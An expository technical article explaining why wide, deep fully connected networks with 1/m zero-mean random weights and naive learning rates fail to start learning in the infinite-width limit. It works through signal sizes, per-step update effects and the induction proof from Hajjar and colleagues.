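# Why wide, deep networks with small zero-mean random weights can fail to start learning

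## Width, initial weight scale and the infinite-width limit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the function's output closer to the right answers on a set of examples. The starting weights are usually drawn at random, independently of one another, from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve's spread is too large, the numbers inside the network grow extremely large, and if it is too small, they shrink almost to zero, as do the changes that training makes. The right spread depends on the network's width, which is the number of units in each layer.

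Theorists study this dependence by letting the width go to infinity, because sums over many units become predictable. Several consistent rules for shrinking the weights as the width grows lead to different kinds of learning. One rule gives the weights a standard deviation of about one over the width. It works very well for shallow networks, but it can prevent learning from starting in networks with four or more layers of weights.

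### The network and one training step

Take a fully connected network, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. It has L hidden layers of m units each, and therefore L+1 sets of weights. For an input ξ, a list of d numbers with d fixed, the network computes

h¹ = W¹ξ

xˡ = σ(hˡ), for l = 1, …, L

hˡ = Wˡxˡ⁻¹, for l = 2, …, L

f(ξ) = Wᴸ⁺¹ · xᴸ

A superscript on W, h or x is the layer number, while a superscript on m is an ordinary power. The vector hˡ holds the pre-activations of layer l, which are the weighted sums its units compute. The vector xˡ holds the activations, which are the results of applying a fixed nonlinear function σ, such as tanh, to each sum. The input weights W¹ form an m-by-d matrix, and the output weights Wᴸ⁺¹ are a list of m numbers. The intermediate matrices W² to Wᴸ are m by m and exist only when L is at least 2. Most networks also add a trainable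 constant, called a bias, to each sum, but the formulas here omit it.

Training needs the derivative of the output with respect to every weight. Backpropagation finds these derivatives by working from the output towards the input. Write gˡ for the derivatives of f with respect to the pre-activations of layer l. The chain rule gives

gᴸ = Wᴸ⁺¹ ⊙ σ′(hᴸ)

gˡ = ((Wˡ⁺¹)ᵀgˡ⁺¹) ⊙ σ′(hˡ), for l = L−1, …, 1

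where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The same matrices that carry activations forward carry these derivatives backward, in transposed form, so a badly scaled matrix does its damage twice.

Consider one hidden weight, joining unit q in layer l−1 to unit j in layer l. The derivative of f with respect to it is the product of two numbers, the backward signal at j and the activation of q. One step of stochastic gradient descent, which uses one training example at a time, is then

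new weight = old weight − (learning rate) × ℓ′ × (backward signal at j) × (activation of q)

where ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss, the measure of error on that example, with respect to the network's output. If either signal is tiny, so is the update, unless the learning rate makes up for it. Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2024), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, analyse networks of exactly this kind, and much of what follows rests on their work.

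### Two kinds of sum

Before training, a pre-activation in layer 2 is a sum of m products, each a weight times an activation. The square of this sum has m² terms, nearly all of which contain two different weights. If the weights are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s, those terms average to zero over the random draw of the weights. The other m terms each average to s² times a squared activation, so the typical size of the sum is s√m times the typical activation.

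Pehlevan and Bordelon (2023), in *Lecture Notes on Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Networks*, extend this calculation from layer to layer and conclude that pre-activations neither grow nor vanish with width only if s is of order 1/√m. The backward recursion has the same form, and the same choice of s also keeps it steady.

If the products have a nonzero average μ, their sum is about mμ, which is far larger than √m when m is large. For example, if ten thousand coin flips are scored +1 for heads and −1 for tails, the total is typically within a hundred or so of zero. If they are scored 1 and 0, the total is about 5,000, give or take 50. Dividing these totals by the number of flips gives roughly 0.01 and 0.5. With a million flips, the figures are 0.001 and 0.5. By the law of large numbers, the average of many terms approaches their mean, whatever that mean is. The central limit theorem describes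 the remaining fluctuations, whose sum has size √m. Dividing by m is therefore right for a sum whose terms share a nonzero mean, but too much by a factor of √m for a sum of independent zero-mean terms.

Training turns sums of the zero-mean kind into sums with a drift. Take one hidden layer and put a factor 1/m in front of the output:

f(ξ) = (1/m) Σ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·ξ), summing over the units r = 1, …, m

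At the start the output weights aᵣ are independent with mean zero, so the sum has size √m and f has size 1/√m. Take one step on the output weights alone, with learning rate ηm, where η does not depend on the width. The derivative of f with respect to aᵣ is σ(wᵣ·ξ)/m, so aᵣ changes by −ηℓ′σ(wᵣ·ξ), and the width has cancelled. On the same input, the output changes by

−ηℓ′ × (1/m) Σ σ(wᵣ·ξ)²

None of these terms is negative, so their average converges to a positive number. A single step moves the output from almost zero to a value that does not shrink as width grows.

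Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, describe the same mechanism in deep networks. An update makes the last layer's activations correlate with the output weights, so a sum that scaled like √m before the update scales like m after it. Golikov (2020), in *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers*, uses this mechanism to classify the limits of networks with one hidden layer. He splits the trained network's output into four sums over units, each growing like √m or m, and asks which choices of weight scale and learning rate give a limit that doesn't vanish, diverge or stay at its starting value. He acknowledges that his rules for combining exponents are heuristic, but he checked the predicted exponents numerically.

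### Parametrizations

A parametrization is a rule for how each layer's initial weight size and learning rate depend on the width m. Hajjar and colleagues write this rule with two exponents per layer, a and c. At every width, the trainable numbers w start as independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. The network computes with W = m⁻ᵃw, so a sets how the initial weight size changes with width. Gradient descent updates w with learning rate ηm⁻ᶜ, so the learning rate grows with width when c is negative.

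| Parametrization | Input weights (layer 1) | Intermediate weights (layers 2 to L) | Output weights (layer L+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | a = 0, c = 0 | a = 1/2, c = 0 | a = 1/2, c = 0 |
| Maximal update (μP) | a = 0, c = −1 | a = 1/2, c = −1 | a = 1, c = −1 |
| Integrable, with naive learning rates | a = 0, c = −1 | a = 1, c = −2 | a = 1, c = −1 |

Under the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parametrization, a very wide network does learn, but each weight moves so little that the activations hardly change, and training amounts to fitting a linear predictor on top of fixed random features. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, which lets every layer learn features in the infinite-width limit. The integrable parametrization strictly specifies only a, giving weights of size 1/m in every layer after the first. It is usually used with the learning rates in the table, which are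 proportional to m for input and output weights and to m² for intermediate ones. Hajjar and colleagues call these learning rates naive.

A network with a single hidden layer has no intermediate matrices, so the middle column of the table does not apply and the last two rows become identical.

In deeper networks, the maximal update and integrable parametrizations have the same effective learning rates and differ only in the initial size of the intermediate weights, which is smaller by a factor of √m in the integrable case, or 32 at width 1,024. The prefactor m⁻ᵃ enters an update twice, once in the gradient with respect to w and again when the change in w passes into W, the matrix the network uses. The effective learning rate for W is therefore ηm^−(2a+c), and 2a + c equals −1, 0 and 1 across the three columns for both parametrizations.

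The same rule can be written in different ways, which matters when checking a real network. Yang and Hu use an exponent a for each layer's prefactor, an exponent b for the standard deviation of its initial weights, and a single exponent c for the learning rate of the whole network. The maximal update parametrization then has a = −1/2, 0 and 1/2 for input, intermediate and output weights, with b = 1/2 and c = 0. Adding b to a and subtracting 2b from c gives the equivalent form with b = 0. Yang and Hu also list the default initialization in the software library PyTorch, which gives intermediate weights a standard deviation of 1/√m. With these defaults, signals do not vanish, but the learning rate must shrink like 1/m to keep the output from blowing up. In the infinite-width limit, the network then behaves like a kernel method, as under the NTK parametrization.

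### Where the 1/m scaling comes from

Although weights of size 1/√m keep signals steady, a factor of 1/m is useful because it makes the output in the one-hidden-layer formula above an average over units. This average depends only on how the pairs (aᵣ, wᵣ) are distributed, and as m → ∞ it becomes an integral over that distribution. A single probability distribution then describes the network, and training changes that distribution.

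*Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen, 2019) reviews the advantages of describing a network by the distribution of its units' weights. A loss that is convex in the network's output is also convex in this distribution, although it is highly non-convex in the individual weights. For the squared loss, under regularity conditions, the lowest error that m units can reach is within order 1/m of the lowest that any distribution can reach. Several groups had also used the infinite-width limit to prove that, under suitable assumptions, gradient descent can find a global optimum or come near one.

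Nguyen then extended the recipe to deeper networks by averaging in every layer after the first. For a network with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units, the second layer's pre-activations are (1/n₁) times a weighted sum over the first layer, and the output is (1/n₂) times a weighted sum over the second. To compensate, he multiplied the learning rates by n₁ for the input weights, n₂ for the output weights and n₁n₂ for the matrix between them. When both layers have width m, these are the naive rates m, m and m². The aim was to keep the quantities of interest, and their changes during training, of order one. An intermediate weight's gradient has a factor of 1/m from its own layer's average and another from the backward signal, and a learning rate of m² cancels both. But 1/m is only an upper bound on the backward signal. Hajjar and colleagues derive the rates from that bound, which rules out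 exploding updates but not vanishing ones.

Nguyen called his derivation non-rigorous and backed it with experiments. In one, he trained five networks with four weight layers on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 units per hidden layer. The networks learned, and the learning curves of the wider ones nearly coincided. This does not contradict the claim that deep networks with 1/m weights cannot start learning, because, as Golikov pointed out, Nguyen drew the initial weights for his multilayer experiments from a distribution with nonzero mean, so the averages did not vanish. Golikov's own analysis found that with zero-mean weights and more than two hidden layers, the limit is trivial under plain gradient descent.

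The early theory allowed such starts because it did not require independent zero-mean weights. Yang and Hu describe the typical construction, in which each unit has a random label and the weight joining two units is a function of both labels, divided by the width. These weights can be correlated with the activations they multiply, so the layer's average can converge to a nonzero value. Independent zero-mean weights are a special case in which the averages are zero. Nguyen and Pham (2020) later made the multilayer limit rigorous in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*. They proved convergence to a global optimum from independent initial weights for networks with two and three weight layers, under regularity and convergence assumptions. For networks of arbitrary depth they needed specially correlated initial weights, because independent ones cause what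 they call strong degeneracy in networks with four or more layers.

Papers disagree about which scaling to call "mean-field" in deep networks. Many use the term for the 1/m rule at any depth, after the two-layer theory. Hajjar and colleagues object that tying the term to one particular scaling is arbitrary for deep networks, and they prefer "integrable", because a sum of m terms of size 1/m converges absolutely. Pehlevan and Bordelon use "mean-field parameterization" for the maximal update rule, in which weights have size 1/√m in the hidden layers and 1/m at the output. The claim that "deep mean-field networks do not learn" is therefore true of the 1/m rule but false of the maximal update rule, and the size of the intermediate weights shows which rule is meant.

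### What "stationary in the limit" means

In ordinary calculus, a stationary point is a setting of the weights at which every derivative of the loss is zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. A wide network with small random weights has a nonzero gradient at any finite width, so it does not start at a stationary point and may well learn given enough steps.

The statement about the limit depends on fixing everything else about a training run before the width m grows. This includes the depth, the examples and their order, the loss, the base learning rate η and the number of steps t. The network is stationary in the limit if, for every t and every input ξ, the output fₜ(ξ) after t steps tends to the same value as the initial output f₀(ξ).

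It matters a great deal whether t is fixed before the width m goes to infinity. Suppose, as an invented example, that the output after t steps were 1.1ᵗ/√m. For any fixed t it goes to zero as m grows, so the network would be stationary in the limit. Yet the output would reach 1 after about 48 steps at width 10,000, and after about 97 at width 100 million. Some work on infinite-width limits lets the training time grow with width instead. Yang and Hu defend fixing t first on practical grounds, citing evidence that for a given computing budget it is better to train a larger model for a shorter time.

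Hajjar and colleagues proved that a network with three or more hidden layers is stationary in this sense if it has independent zero-mean Gaussian initial weights in the integrable parametrization, naive learning rates and a smooth activation with σ(0) = 0. As the width m grows, its output tends to zero both at initialization and after any fixed number of training steps. This happens because each intermediate weight matrix initially shrinks the signals passing through it by a factor of about √m, while the naive learning rates are large enough only for matrices that preserve signal size.

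## Computing how large the signals are at initialization

In the integrable parametrization, each matrix after the first shrinks the signals by a factor of about √m, and these factors multiply with depth. Counting the matrices a signal has passed through therefore gives its size in the untrained network.

The size of a layer's activations here means their root mean square, which is the square root of the average of the m squared activations. Yang and Hu call this the coordinate size of a vector. The notation Θ(m^(−1/2)) means that a size shrinks like 1/√m as the width m grows, up to a constant factor.

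### The forward pass

The input weights have standard deviation one, and each unit in the first hidden layer sums only d terms. Its pre-activation is therefore Gaussian with variance ‖ξ‖², the sum of the squared inputs, at any width, so the activations x¹ do not shrink as the network gets wider.

From the second layer on, each pre-activation is a sum of m zero-mean terms, so its size is s√m times that of the incoming activations. Here s = 1/m, so the pre-activations of layer 2 are √m times smaller than the activations of layer 1.

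What happens next depends on σ. ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. It therefore passes the reduction on in full. Layer 3 receives activations of size m^(−1/2), and its own weights reduce them by another m^(−1/2). Repeating this gives

hˡ and xˡ have size Θ(m^(−(l−1)/2)), for l = 1, …, L

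f(ξ) has size Θ(m^(−L/2))

The output is smaller than the last hidden layer's activations by another factor of about 1/√m, because it is also a sum of m zero-mean terms with weights of size 1/m.

### Why smooth activations act as linear ones

For small z, tanh(z) is approximately z, although tanh does not scale in proportion to its input in general. At width 1,024, the second layer's pre-activations have a typical size of 1/32, and tanh(1/32) differs from 1/32 by about 0.03%. The inputs to later layers are even smaller, so the approximation improves with depth as well as width.

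The same argument works for any smooth σ with σ(0) = 0 and a nonzero slope σ′(0). Near zero, σ(h) ≈ σ′(0)h, and Hajjar and colleagues use this to write the pre-activations of layer l as

hˡ ≈ σ′(0)^(l−2) Wˡ ⋯ W³ h²

The untrained network therefore applies its nonlinearity fully only in the first hidden layer. The later layers together are close to a product of random matrices, and the signal sizes are the same as for ReLU.

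Each layer multiplies the signal by the activation's slope at zero, which is 1 for tanh and 1/2 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Hajjar and colleagues cancel this factor by multiplying the initial weights by 1/|σ′(0)|, which is 2 for GELU. Under ordinary scaling, where pre-activations have order one, a GELU layer keeps about 0.45 to 0.5 of the signal's variance, according to *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Here it keeps only a quarter, the square of the slope, because the inputs are too close to zero to reach the steeper part of the GELU curve.

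ReLU does not become linear for small inputs, because about half of its units still output zero. This halves the mean square at each layer, and making the weights √2 times larger compensates for it. None of these constants changes the power of m.

### The backward pass

The derivative of f with respect to a last-layer pre-activation is one output weight times the slope of the activation function, with no sum over units. The weight has size 1/m and the slope has order one, so gᴸ has size 1/m.

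To go one layer back, each unit adds up m derivatives from the layer above, weighted by one column of the matrix between them. This is again a sum of m zero-mean terms with weights of size 1/m, so it costs another factor of m^(−1/2). The slopes σ′(hˡ) have order one. For smooth activations they are close to σ′(0) in every layer after the first, and for ReLU they are 0 or 1. Hence

gˡ has size Θ(m^(−1) · m^(−(L−l)/2)), for l = 1, …, L

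and the first layer's derivative has size m^(−(L+1)/2). The forward signal is weakest near the output and the backward signal is weakest near the input.

The argument for the backward pass has a gap because it treats each matrix as independent of the vector it multiplies, although backpropagation reuses the matrices of the forward pass. The vector gˡ contains σ′(hˡ), and hˡ was computed with Wˡ, whose transpose multiplies gˡ.

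Reuse of this kind can matter. Hajjar and colleagues give the example of a random matrix with entries of size 1/√m. Applying its transpose to a fixed vector z, and then the matrix itself, gives z plus random noise of about the same size. Two independent matrices would give only noise.

In the first backward pass, however, the extra term is proportional to the average of the product of the incoming backward signal and σ″(hˡ). The backward signal begins with the output weights, which have mean zero and are independent of the whole forward pass. The average is therefore zero, so the count of factors is correct.

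### Six hidden layers of 1,024 units

With L = 6 and m = 1,024, which are the dimensions Hajjar and colleagues used in their experiments, √m is 32. Every factor of m^(−1/2) is then 1/32. Ignoring constants, the sizes are:

| Layer | Activations | Derivative of the output with respect to pre-activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.03 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
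| 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 |
| Output | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | – |

The last-layer activations have passed through five matrices, so their size is 32⁻⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is below the smallest positive number half-precision arithmetic can represent, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The output is another 32 times smaller. The first-layer derivative starts at 1/1,024 and also passes through five matrices. The weight updates shrink along with these signals.

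For ReLU, the table holds if the weights of every hidden layer include the extra factor of √2 and the input has length one. Without the √2, the last-layer activations are another 8 times smaller, which is minor compared with the 33-million-fold reduction from width.

### The same network with 1/√m weights

If the intermediate weights instead have size 1/√m and nothing else changes, the activations have order one in all six layers, at both width 1,024 and width one million.

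The backward signal also passes through the intermediate matrices without shrinking, so its size depends on the output weights. In the maximal update parametrization these weights have size 1/m, so the derivative is about 1/1,024 from the first layer to the sixth, and the initial output is about 1/32. In the NTK parametrization they have size 1/√m, so the derivative is about 1/32 in every layer and the initial output is of order one. Derivatives shrink with width in both cases because m units share the influence on the output, but they don't shrink with distance from the output. In the integrable network, the derivative shrinks by a factor of 33 million on its way back to the first layer.

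The scale of the output weights is less constrained than that of the intermediate weights. Yang and Hu show that 1/√m is only an upper limit for the output weights, so the maximal update parametrization can use 1/m.

### Activations that change the count

Some activations are flat at zero, and they shrink the signal much faster. Call σ homogeneous of degree p if multiplying its input by a positive λ multiplies its output by λᵖ. ReLU has degree 1 and its square has degree 2. With degree 2, an activation function that receives 1/32 returns about 1/1,024. Each layer thus raises the previous size to the power p before its weights contribute their own m^(−1/2), which gives

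hˡ has size Θ(m^(−(1 + p + … + p^(l−2))/2)), for l = 2, …, L

For squared ReLU, the pre-activations of layers 2 through 6 contain 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 factors of m^(−1/2), respectively. At width 1,024, the pre-activations of layer 6 are therefore about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision.

The derivatives shrink further in the backward pass because the slope of such a function is also small near zero. Each layer multiplies the derivative by σ′(hˡ), which scales as |hˡ|^(p−1). Hajjar and colleagues work through the product and get a first-layer derivative of size m^(−(1 + 1 + p + … + p^(L−1))/2). This equals the earlier m^(−(L+1)/2) when p = 1, and m^(−32) when p = 2 and L = 6.

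Activation functions with σ(0) ≠ 0 fail in a different way. The sigmoid, for instance, equals 1/2 at zero. Its second-layer pre-activations still shrink like m^(−1/2), but the activations approach 1/2. The third layer therefore receives inputs of order 1, and its pre-activations again have size m^(−1/2). The forward signal does not vanish, but in every unit after the first layer it approaches σ(0) for every input.

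The difference between the network's activations on two inputs shows how much information about the input survives. The constant cancels, and the difference shrinks by m^(−1/2) at each matrix, as the whole signal did before. In the example above, two inputs would produce last-layer activations that are both very close to 1/2 and differ by at most 3 × 10⁻⁸. The sigmoid's slope of 1/4 at zero reduces this difference by roughly another factor of a thousand. Checking only the average size of the activations would miss this problem. The backward signal has the same powers of m as before, because it depends on σ′(0) and not on σ(0).

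Biases can also hide this shrinkage. If they start as random numbers of size 1/m, they keep the pre-activations from shrinking much below that size. At layer 3 the weighted sum and the bias both have size 1/m, and from layer 4 on the bias is larger. The last-layer activations in the example would then be about 0.001 and almost entirely unrelated to the input. Biases usually start at zero, as Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) point out in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, and the formulas then hold unchanged.

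### How this differs from the ordinary vanishing gradient

Signals can also vanish in deep networks whose weights have size 1/√m, meaning variance s²/m for some constant s. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) gives the standard result that, in a very wide network of this kind, each layer multiplies the variance of the output's derivatives with respect to the input by a number χ₁, which depends on s and σ but not on the width. The derivatives vanish with depth if χ₁ is below 1, explode if it is above 1 and keep their size if it equals 1.

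The remedy is to choose s well, and two common recipes do this. Glorot initialization uses a variance of 1/m and suits activations that are nearly linear around zero. He initialization uses 2/m and suits ReLU. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) describes such recipes as one of the main practical results of the theory of signal sizes. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* notes that the forward pass sets the variance by the number of incoming connections and the backward pass by the number of outgoing ones. The two requirements match when neighbouring layers have the same width.

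In the integrable parametrization, each layer scales the signal by a factor of about 1/√m, which goes to zero as the width m grows. Multiplying the weights by a constant can't fix this at every width. For example, in a ReLU network, multiplying the 1/m weights by 32√2 (about 45) reproduces He initialization exactly at width 1,024, and the signals are steady. With the same constant, each layer doubles the signal at width 256, halves it at width 4,096, and quarters it at width 16,384. A multiplier that worked at every width would have to grow like √m, which amounts to using 1/√m weights.

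The two problems also become harmful at very different depths. In a ReLU network whose weights have standard deviation 1/√m, without He's factor of √2, the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer. It takes 50 layers to shrink as much as it does in five layers of the integrable network of width 1,024.

Kogler and colleagues study leaky ReLU, which has a small nonzero slope for negative inputs. They prove that after l layers the length of the activation vector is roughly e^(lλ), where λ is a growth rate. With Gaussian weights, λ is the logarithm of the weights' standard deviation plus a term that depends only on the width and the negative slope. He initialization gives a negative λ in narrow networks. At width 2 with a negative slope of 0.1, λ is about −0.82, so each layer shrinks the vector to about 44% of its previous length. As the width grows, λ rises to zero.

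Switching from He initialization to 1/m scaling divides the standard deviation of the weights by √m, which subtracts half the logarithm of m from λ. λ is then about −3.5 at width 1,024 and about −4.9 at width 16,384. Extra width therefore worsens the vanishing under 1/m scaling, whereas it removes the vanishing that remains under He initialization.

Recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every time step, should behave the same way. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* reports that signals in very wide recurrent networks propagate as if each step had its own independent weights. If the recurrent weights have size 1/m, the signal from an input k steps ago should therefore shrink by a factor of about m^(k/2) before it reaches the current state.

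One can test a real network by initializing it at two widths, one four times the other, and measuring the ratio of each hidden layer's activation size to the previous layer's. If the ratio is below 1 but the same at both widths, the variance constant is wrong. If it halves at the larger width, the weights follow the 1/m rule. For activations with σ(0) ≠ 0 or networks with random biases, the same test works on the difference between the activations for two inputs.

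## Working out whether any weight update survives

In a wide network, one training step changes every weight, most of them by only a tiny amount. Whether the network learns depends on the combined effect of these changes on the next layer. That effect is a product of the learning rate, the layer's incoming activations and the backward signal that reaches it, so it vanishes if any one of these factors does.

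### The effect of one step

Suppose the network takes a step on a training example ξ and then processes another input ζ. The step adds a matrix to Wˡ. The entry joining unit q to unit j is the backward signal at j times the activation of q, multiplied by −ηℓ′ and a power of the width. Applying this matrix to the activations that ζ produces gives the step's direct effect on layer l:

(change in Wˡ) xˡ⁻¹(ζ) = −ηℓ′ × m^(−(2a+c)) × [xˡ⁻¹(ξ) · xˡ⁻¹(ζ)] × gˡ(ξ)

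The bracket is a sum of m products, so it equals m times their average. Call that average the overlap:

Aˡ⁻¹ = (1/m) [xˡ⁻¹(ξ) · xˡ⁻¹(ζ)]

It is large when the two inputs excite the same units. Pairing the spare factor of m with the backward signal, and putting a = 1 for the integrable parametrization, gives

effect on layer l = −ηℓ′ × m^(−(2+c)) × Aˡ⁻¹ × (m gˡ), for l = 2, …, L

The scaled backward signal, m gˡ, has order one in a network whose backward signal does not vanish, because gˡ is then about 1/m.

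The first and last layers have simpler versions, since the input has a fixed length and the output is a single number:

effect on layer 1 = −ηℓ′ × m^(−(1+c)) × (ξ · ζ) × (m g¹)

effect on the output = −ηℓ′ × m^(−(1+c)) × Aᴸ

A step also changes the activations that reach layer l from below, and the old matrix Wˡ passes that change on. The initial part of an intermediate matrix shrinks its input by a factor of about √m, so the change passed on this way cannot have an effect of order one. The output weights are an exception because the last hidden layer's activations change in proportion to gᴸ, which contains the output weights. The changes therefore line up with those weights and do not cancel when summed.

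### Deriving the naive learning rates

If neither signal vanishes, the overlap and the scaled backward signal both have order one. The effect of a step then has order one only if the remaining power of m is zero. That requires c = −2 for the intermediate matrices and c = −1 for the input and output weights. These values give the naive learning rates.

Pham and Nguyen (2020), in *A general framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, use the same rates and multiply the learning rate of each bias by the width of its layer. Their stated purpose is to make the trainable weights w, before the factor of 1/m, move by an amount of order one. The corresponding entries of W move by about 1/m, which is also their typical starting size.

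The step still has a much larger effect than the starting values, because its contributions to a pre-activation add up while theirs mostly cancel.

If a signal vanishes, however, the naive rates leave its shrinkage uncorrected.

### Two, three and four weight layers

The table gives the power of m in the direct effect of the first step, for the naive rates and an activation such as tanh, which is zero at zero and has a nonzero slope there. An entry of 1 means the effect does not shrink with width.

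| Network | Input weights | W² | W³ | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weight layers (L = 1) | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Three weight layers (L = 2) | m^(−1/2) | 1 | – | m^(−1) |
| Four weight layers (L = 3) | m^(−1) | m^(−1/2) | m^(−1) | m^(−2) |

With two weight layers there is no intermediate matrix, no signal vanishes, and both sets of weights learn at once.

With three weight matrices, W² lies between the first hidden layer, whose activations have order one, and the last, whose scaled backward signal has order one. The update to W² therefore has full effect. The backward signal reaching the input weights has passed through W² and shrunk by a factor of √m. The activations reaching the output weights have shrunk by the same factor, so their overlap shrinks by a factor of m.

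One working matrix is enough. Write uⱼ for the initial trainable output weights, which are standard normal. After the first step, the pre-activation of unit j in layer 2 is, up to terms that vanish with width,

h²ⱼ(ζ) = −κuⱼ, where κ = ηℓ′σ′(0)A¹

The output is then the average of uⱼσ(−κuⱼ) over the units. For small κ, the output is close to −ηℓ′σ′(0)²A¹, which does not depend on the width. On the training example, A¹ is positive, so the output moves in the direction that reduces the loss.

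The output and input weights start learning at the second step, one step after W². Layer 2 now has activations of order one, so the output weights can learn. The input weights also receive a signal, because the transpose of the update to W² multiplies the new backward signal and returns a multiple of x¹. The multiplier is an average over units of the product of the scaled backward signals from the two steps, and it has order one.

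With four weight layers, every weight matrix has shrunken incoming activations, a shrunken backward signal, or both. For W², the activations are still large enough, but the backward signal has passed through W³ and shrunk by √m. For W³, the backward signal is large enough, but the activations of layer 2 have shrunk both before and after the step, so the overlap between them is of order 1/m. The backward signal to the input weights shrinks twice, through W³ and W², and so do the activations that reach the output weights.

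At width 1,024, the largest of the four effects is about 0.03, on layer 2, and the effect on layer 3 is about 0.001. These effects are significant relative to the signals they change. The untrained pre-activations of layer 2 are also about 0.03, so one step with a base learning rate near 1 can change them substantially. In the infinite-width limit, however, the absolute size of the effects is what matters, and it goes to zero.

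More depth makes the problem worse. For L ≥ 2, the first step's direct effect on layer l has size m^(−(L+l−4)/2) for l from 2 to L. In a network with six hidden layers of 1,024 units, the largest effect is again on layer 2, at about 10⁻⁶. The effect is about 10⁻¹² on layer 6 and, through the output weights, about 10⁻¹⁵ on the output.

### The short version: set the intermediate matrices to zero

The threshold at four weight layers also follows from a shorter argument. In the infinite-width limit, an intermediate matrix with independent zero-mean weights of size 1/m maps its input activations to zero. One can therefore replace each such matrix with the zero matrix and check whether any gradient remains.

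With three weight layers, W² is the only matrix between two hidden layers. The gradient of the output with respect to W² is the backward signal at layer 2 times the activations of layer 1. Neither factor is multiplied by W², so setting W² to zero does not eliminate the gradient. W² moves away from zero on the first step, and the network starts to learn.

With four weight matrices, the two in the middle, W² and W³, are both zero. The gradient for W² is zero because it passes back through W³. The gradient for W³ is zero because it depends on the activations of layer 2, which are σ(0) = 0 when W² is zero. Neither matrix can change until the other does. The input weights receive no backward signal, and the activations reaching the output weights are zero, so every gradient is exactly zero.

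Single numbers behave the same way. The derivative of the product abc with respect to b is ac, which can be nonzero when b is zero. The derivative of abcd with respect to b is acd, and with respect to c it is abd. If b and c are both zero, all four derivatives of abcd are zero.

Two papers from 2020 stated the threshold before anyone proved it. Golikov derived it from his heuristic rules for exponents. Yang and Hu gave it as a remark in an appendix comparing their limits with earlier mean-field theories of deep networks. They observed that when weights are drawn from a standard normal and divided by the width, the pre-activations go to zero by the law of large numbers. The gradients then vanish if there are more than two hidden layers, and the function is, in their words, "stuck at initialization".

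### The theorem

Hajjar and colleagues supplied the proof. In full, their proposition assumes the following:

- The network is fully connected, with L ≥ 3 hidden layers, and uses the integrable parametrization with naive learning rates. The initial weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero.
- The activation satisfies σ(0) = 0 and has a derivative everywhere. Neither σ nor its derivative is zero everywhere, and both are pseudo-Lipschitz, which means that they can grow and vary no faster than a polynomial allows and cannot jump.
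- The loss has a continuous derivative with respect to the network's output.

Then for every base learning rate, fixed sequence of training examples, number of steps t and input ξ, the output fₜ(ξ) tends to zero as the width grows, with probability one over the random initial weights. The network may have biases, provided those after the first layer carry the same factor of 1/m as the weights.

The result is Proposition 3.1 in the 2021 preprint by Hajjar and colleagues and Proposition 5 in the 2024 journal version, with the same hypotheses and conclusion. Both abstracts refer to networks with "more than four layers", but L ≥ 3 includes networks with exactly four.

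### Why later steps do not revive the signal

A calculation for the first step is not enough, because training can turn sums that cancel into sums that add up. In a network with three weight layers, this is how the input weights begin to update on the second step. The proof uses induction to rule out such a change in the sums at every later step.

Suppose that up to some step the following hold in the infinite-width limit:

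- The activations of layer 1 are the same as before training.
- The pre-activations of layers 2 to L are zero, and so is the output.
- The scaled backward signal is zero in layers 1 to L−1. In layer L it is still the initial output weight times σ′(0).

All of this holds before training and follows from the signal sizes at initialization. Once training has begun, each weight matrix equals its initial value plus one update for each past step, and the proof tracks the next forward and backward passes through these matrices.

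In the forward pass, each past update to W¹ contributes a multiple of an earlier m g¹, which is zero, so layer 1 does not change. At layer 2, the initial matrix contributes a term of order 1/√m, and each past update contributes A¹ times an earlier m g². The overlap A¹ is nonzero because layer 1 is active, so an update's contribution vanishes only if m g² is zero. It is zero because layer 2 is not the last hidden layer, and this is the step where the proof needs L ≥ 3.

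From layer 3 to layer L, the backward factor may survive, as it does in layer L, but the overlap vanishes because both activations in it have gone to σ(0) = 0. The updates to the output weights vanish for the same reason, so the output stays at zero. The loss derivative ℓ′ then converges to its value at zero output, which need not be small, so the network can fail to learn even when its errors are large.

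In the backward pass, the output weights have changed only by multiples of earlier xᴸ, which are zero, so the scaled backward signal in layer L is unchanged. The signal reaches layer L−1 through the transpose of Wᴸ, whose initial part shrinks it by a factor of √m. Each past update to Wᴸ contributes the earlier activations xᴸ⁻¹ times an average of products of old and new backward signals in layer L. That average is σ′(0)², which can be nonzero, but the activations xᴸ⁻¹ vanish because L−1 is at least 2. This is the second time the proof uses L ≥ 3.

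In the lower layers, the average of products is zero because the backward signal in the layer above has vanished. This includes layer 1, even though its activations do not vanish. Every assumption therefore still holds after one training step.

Each step adds a term that vanishes as the width grows, so the sum over a fixed number of steps also vanishes. This argument would no longer apply if the number of steps grew with the width.

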